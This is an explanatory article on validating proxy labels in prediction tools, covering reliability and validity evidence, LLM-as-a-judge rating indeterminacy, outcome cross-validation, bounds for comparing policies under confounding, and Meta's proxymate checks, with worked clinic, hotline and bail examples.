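The five papers on combining a model with human judgement, by Gao, Madras, Wilder, Tan, Hilgard and their co-authors, treat the proxy and the target outcome as the same. Some of their methods learn where people do worse than the model and give the model those cases. Suppose hotline workers are right about danger in 80% of calls and about removal in 65%, while a model is right about danger in 70% and about removal in 75%. With removal as the label, such a method would give calls to the model, even though the workers are better at recognising danger.

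Methods that compare judges, or that predict the outcome under one decision, can estimate how many jailed defendants police would have arrested after release, but not how many would have committed crimes.

### Reliability and validity

Social scientists have long had to measure things they can't observe. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) draws on their methods and argues that fairness is itself a construct that statistical formulas capture imperfectly. Coston and co-authors (2023) examined the validity of risk assessment tools in a similar way.

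A measure's *reliability* is how consistently it gives the same result for the same thing. Guerdan and colleagues compare poor reliability to statistical variance and poor validity to statistical bias. Toxicity ratings tend to be unreliable because they vary between raters. Hospital bills are extremely reliable, since two clerks who add up the same bills will get the same total, but that total can still be a poor guide to a patient's need for care.

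Validity takes more work to establish. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on testing AI systems, describes several kinds of evidence that a clinic could also collect.

| Evidence | Question for the clinic | Why a good result isn't proof |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do bills reflect every kind of need, including mental illness? | The experts who answer may share a blind spot |
| Convergent | Do bills rise with nurses' ratings of need? | Bills and ratings both miss people who never come in |
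| Discriminant | Are bills unrelated to things that aren't need, such as distance from a hospital? | The clinic may not have thought of the thing that matters |
| Predictive | Do patients with high bills have more emergencies later? | Emergency visits are another proxy |
| Consequential | What happens once staff know that high bills win a place? | Staff may behave well in a trial and differently later |

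Collecting more correlations doesn't show which underlying trait a proxy measures. The chapter gives the example of four test scores that rise and fall together. Either two related abilities or one general ability could explain the pattern, and both explanations can imply exactly the same correlations. Bills, clinic visits and prescriptions pose the same problem, because either illness or access to care could raise all three.

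An intervention can sometimes distinguish between explanations that correlations can't. Under Denny Borsboom's definition, which this chapter uses, a measure is valid only if the construct exists and changes in it cause changes in the measure. If a rise in hospital prices pushes more patients over the clinic's threshold for need, for example, the label is responding to prices rather than need. Clean tests like this are rare, and passing one rules out only one source of error.

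Researchers often skip the discriminant test. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 papers that measure social concepts, such as political bias, from text. Eleven gave rigorous evidence of reliability, but none of the 17 fully showed that its measure was distinct from irrelevant features such as topic and writing style. Some researchers may have run checks they didn't report.

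Li and colleagues proposed five checks and tried two of them on a score for gratitude in short comments. To check reliability, they scored 2,000 comments in eight slightly different ways. The scores agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the discriminant check, they tried to predict the gratitude score from features they considered irrelevant. Length and style explained 2% of the variation in the score, but topic explained 78%.

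The researchers take this as a sign that the score can largely be recovered from things other than gratitude. But the topic features, which were supposed to be irrelevant, probably contained much of what they wanted to measure. The researchers derived these features from the words in the comments, and people usually express gratitude with words like "thanks". The features alone identified grateful comments with an AUROC of 0.97, and adding the score raised this only to 0.98. A clinic would have the same problem with age. Older patients cost more, but they are also more often ill, and no statistical test can determine whether the clinic should count age as a distraction.

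### When careful raters disagree

Reliability can be low even when raters are careful, because an ambiguous comment can have more than one reasonable rating. This affects "LLM-as-a-judge" systems, in which a large language model rates another AI system's output in place of people. Developers usually validate the judge by treating the majority vote of several human raters as the truth, although that vote is also a proxy.

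*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) tested this practice on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. Judges selected this way performed up to 31% worse than those selected by methods that allow for several correct answers.

One cause is the rating form. Suppose four of ten raters would accept only "not toxic" for a comment and the other six would accept either answer. If the form allows only one answer and the six all choose "not toxic", the record shows a unanimous vote.

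An earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), explored this effect with five judges and a public set of online comments. The data contained only single answers, so the researchers assumed that 30% of raters who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". Under this assumption, the judge that agreed most closely with the majority vote matched the raters' decisions to allow or block comments 55% of the time, while the best judge matched them 84% of the time. Guerdan and colleagues suggest adding a "maybe" option where possible, so that a single answer records what the rater thinks. Letting raters tick every reasonable answer would also record this.

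### Scoring a model on labels it didn't learn from

Courts and agencies usually record several outcomes. In *outcome cross-validation*, developers train a model on one of them and test how well it predicts the others. If experts consider all the outcomes relevant to the decision, a model trained on a good proxy should predict each reasonably well.

Kleinberg and colleagues' bail study used this approach to address an objection. Their model predicted missed court dates, but the judges may also have been trying to prevent new crimes, so the model could have outperformed them on missed court dates by releasing dangerous people. The researchers therefore checked the model's release rule against other outcomes, including arrests for violent crime, and found that it would have reduced those as well. This weakens the objection but doesn't eliminate it, because all the outcomes came from police and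 court records and were available only for defendants whom a judge had released.

Outcome cross-validation is harder to interpret when the outcomes disagree. Suppose a child welfare agency has two models, one trained to predict repeat hotline calls and the other to predict foster care placement. The table gives invented AUROCs for each.

| Outcome used for scoring | Model trained on repeat calls | Model trained on placement |
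|---|---|---|
| The model's own label | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Investigator substantiated the allegation | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Agency accepted the family for services | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Hospital admitted the child with an injury | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The repeat-call model would score higher on an ordinary test with held-out cases, 0.78 to 0.72. The placement model scores higher on two of the three new outcomes, but choosing it for that reason could be a mistake. The agency's own decisions shape substantiation, services and placement, so the placement model may score well by learning beliefs that the staff share, as in De-Arteaga and colleagues' tests.

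Hospital admission is the only new outcome that the agency doesn't decide, and the repeat-call model predicts it better. That doesn't settle the choice either, because few neglected children go to hospital with an injury, which makes admissions a poor measure of neglect. The agency would first have to decide how much of its work is about injury and how much is about neglect.

It could also test both models on an outcome they shouldn't predict, as Li and colleagues recommend. If the placement model predicted which families later applied for help with rent, with an AUROC of 0.80, it would be better at finding poverty than at finding any of the outcomes in the table. Some overlap is expected because poverty and neglect can go together, but an AUROC that high would be a reason to look closely at what the model had learned.

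### Simulations in which the truth is available

When the true outcome is missing, researchers can test a method on synthetic data. They generate both the target outcome and a faulty proxy, give the method only the proxy, and check its output against the target. Guerdan and colleagues first tested their correction, RW-SL, this way.

One problem with simulations is that researchers invent the errors too. Guerdan and colleagues warn that simulations often use a custom design that highlights the problem a method addresses. For example, the tests of RW-SL used the fixed error rates that the method assumes.

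A more demanding test breaks the assumption on purpose. The clinic could simulate patients whose bills miss 30% of need in town and 35% in the villages, then raise the village figure to 40% and 50%, and note when the correction starts to select the wrong people. If the selection stays sensible up to 40%, the clinic knows it can tolerate that much error. Fogliato and colleagues' sensitivity analysis gives courts similar information about fairness findings. Neither method measures how much error an organisation's data contain.

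### Imagining a perfect prediction

In the Oracle Test, developers ask what concerns would remain if a model predicted the proxy perfectly. The test comes from a 2018 case study by Chouldechova and colleagues of a child maltreatment hotline. It requires no data, so developers can use it before they build anything. Because the imagined model makes no prediction errors, the remaining concerns are often about the label.

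A model that predicted missed court dates perfectly would give the same score to a defendant who will miss his because the bus doesn't run that early and one who will miss his because he plans to leave the state. If the court cares about flight, that is a fault in the label. A ride to court might solve the first defendant's problem, but the score doesn't show that.

The test produces a list of concerns but no estimate of their size. The list also depends on who writes it, and a public defender would probably write a different one from a prosecutor. Everyone involved would miss some faults. In the pneumonia case, a perfect predictor of recorded deaths would have correctly rated patients with asthma as low-risk. A team that didn't know those patients had been sent to intensive care might have had no reason to object.

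### Is the new policy better than the old one?

A tool with an imperfect label may still improve on what an organisation does now. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* uses Johnson and Zhang's term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for how an organisation would decide without a predictive model. Without one, organisations often allocate housing vouchers using priority categories that mix health needs, local ties and ideas about who deserves help.

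Selective labels and confounding make it hard to compare a model with existing decisions. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) calculates a range that must contain the difference in performance between the two. Its main idea is that some of the missing outcomes don't affect the comparison.

Suppose physicians tested 200 of 1,000 patients for a disease, and a model would have chosen 200 patients who only partly overlap with that group. Only the patients the physicians tested have results.

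| Who would test the patient | Patients | Have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians and model | 100 | 60 |
| Physicians only | 100 | 30 |
| Model only | 100 | Unknown |
| Neither | 700 | Unknown |

A decision is correct if an ill patient gets a test or a healthy one does not. Depending on the unknown outcomes, the physicians made between 90 and 890 correct decisions, and the model would make between 130 and 930. Subtracting one range from the other suggests that the model could be from 76 percentage points worse to 84 points better.

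Most of that range is impossible, because its ends require the 700 patients neither policy would test to be ill when we score one policy and healthy when we score the other. Both policies treat these patients the same way, so their outcomes add the same amount to both scores and cancel when we subtract one score from the other. The outcomes of the 100 patients both policies would test cancel for the same reason.

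That leaves the patients on whom the policies disagree. Among those whom only the physicians would test, the model is right about the 70 healthy ones and wrong about the 30 ill ones, a net gain of 40 over the physicians. If *u* of the 100 patients whom only the model would test are ill, the model is right about *u* of them and the physicians about 100 − *u*. Altogether:

model's correct decisions − physicians' correct decisions = 40 + *u* − (100 − *u*) = 2*u* − 60

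Since *u* lies between 0 and 100, the model is between 6 points worse and 14 points better than the physicians. The physicians found 30 ill patients among their 100, so the model is better if more than 30 of its own 100 are ill.

Narrowing the range further requires an assumption about what the physicians knew. Guerdan and colleagues allow several, including comparisons between decision-makers who differ in leniency. Another option is to assume a limit on how much hidden information could have changed a patient's odds of being tested. Suppose 40% of tested patients with similar files were ill, and the limit implies that the risk among untested patients differs from 40% by a factor of at most 1.2. Then *u* is between 33 and 48, and the model is 0.7 to 3.6 points better. With a factor of 1.4, *u* could be as low as 29, and the model might be worse.

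In simulations, cancelling let the researchers confirm that two policies found different shares of the positive cases even if hidden information shifted the odds by a factor of 2.3. When they calculated the ranges separately, they could do so only up to a factor of 1.4. However, the narrower range that cancelling produced contained the truth less often in small samples, and it failed when hidden information exceeded the assumed limit. Cancelling also makes no difference to the share of tested patients who turn out to be ill, because that figure doesn't involve people whom neither policy would test.

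The researchers then applied the method to the public data from the health audit. They compared the existing policy, in which physicians who could see a risk score decided whom to enrol, with a proposed cut-off on predicted cost alone. The cut-off seemed to do worse. Its *negative predictive value*, the share of its rejections that were correct, was lower in every subgroup except white patients under 65, for whom the range for the difference included zero. With a separate range for each policy, the researchers could have concluded this only for patients aged 65 and over. The cut-off also had a higher expected loss if turning away a sick patient was ten times as bad as enrolling a healthy one.

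Guerdan and colleagues don't present this as an evaluation of the real programme. The records were artificial, and the researchers allowed hidden information to shift the odds by a factor of only 1.2. With so few patients enrolled, the ranges would have been too wide to be useful, so they kept all the enrolled patients and sampled 2,000 of the others.

The method also assumes that recorded outcomes are correct, and a faulty label can easily reverse a narrow result. Suppose the test in the example missed the disease in 15 of the 100 patients whom only the physicians would test, so 45 were ill, not 30. Even if the range for *u* was right, the model would be between 2.3 points worse and 0.6 points better. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that cancelling might help with measurement error too, but they haven't tested this.

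### When a few true outcomes are available

Some organisations can get the true outcome for part of their data by waiting longer or paying experts. Meta's *proxymate* software sets a fixed order for checking a proxy against those cases. The analyst first checks whether the cases with true outcomes resemble the rest. The next checks are whether the proxy is right about individual cases, whether it gives the right overall figure, and whether its relationship to the true outcome holds in other periods or places. In two of the six uses that Meta describes, the checks led teams to reject every candidate proxy.

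One of those teams wanted to know how common scams were among more than a million accounts on a messaging platform. Experts had reviewed about 42,000 accounts, mostly ones that someone or something had already flagged, and 31.9% of the reviewed accounts were scams. After the team weighted the sample to resemble all accounts, the estimate fell to 3.0%, though the weights were too unstable for that to be a firm figure. A standard statistical correction, applied without the weighting, would have given 10.7%. The three candidate proxies had also performed well on the flagged accounts, but after weighting they caught only 17% to 32% of scams. (Meta altered its published figures for confidentiality and says that their relative sizes are unchanged.)

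The order of the checks matters because the correction method was sound but was applied to the wrong sample. The expert reviews are also a proxy for the truth, so if the experts tend to miss a certain kind of scam, none of the checks will detect it.

A team at Meta needed to know how the company's experiments affected unpaid bills. These took more than 60 days to become clear, so the team built a model to forecast them immediately. The forecasts were too noisy to pass the checks on individual cases, but the model correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 23 of 27 comparisons from 22 past experiments. Meta now uses this proxy to decide whether a change helps or hurts, and waits for the real figures when the size of the effect matters.
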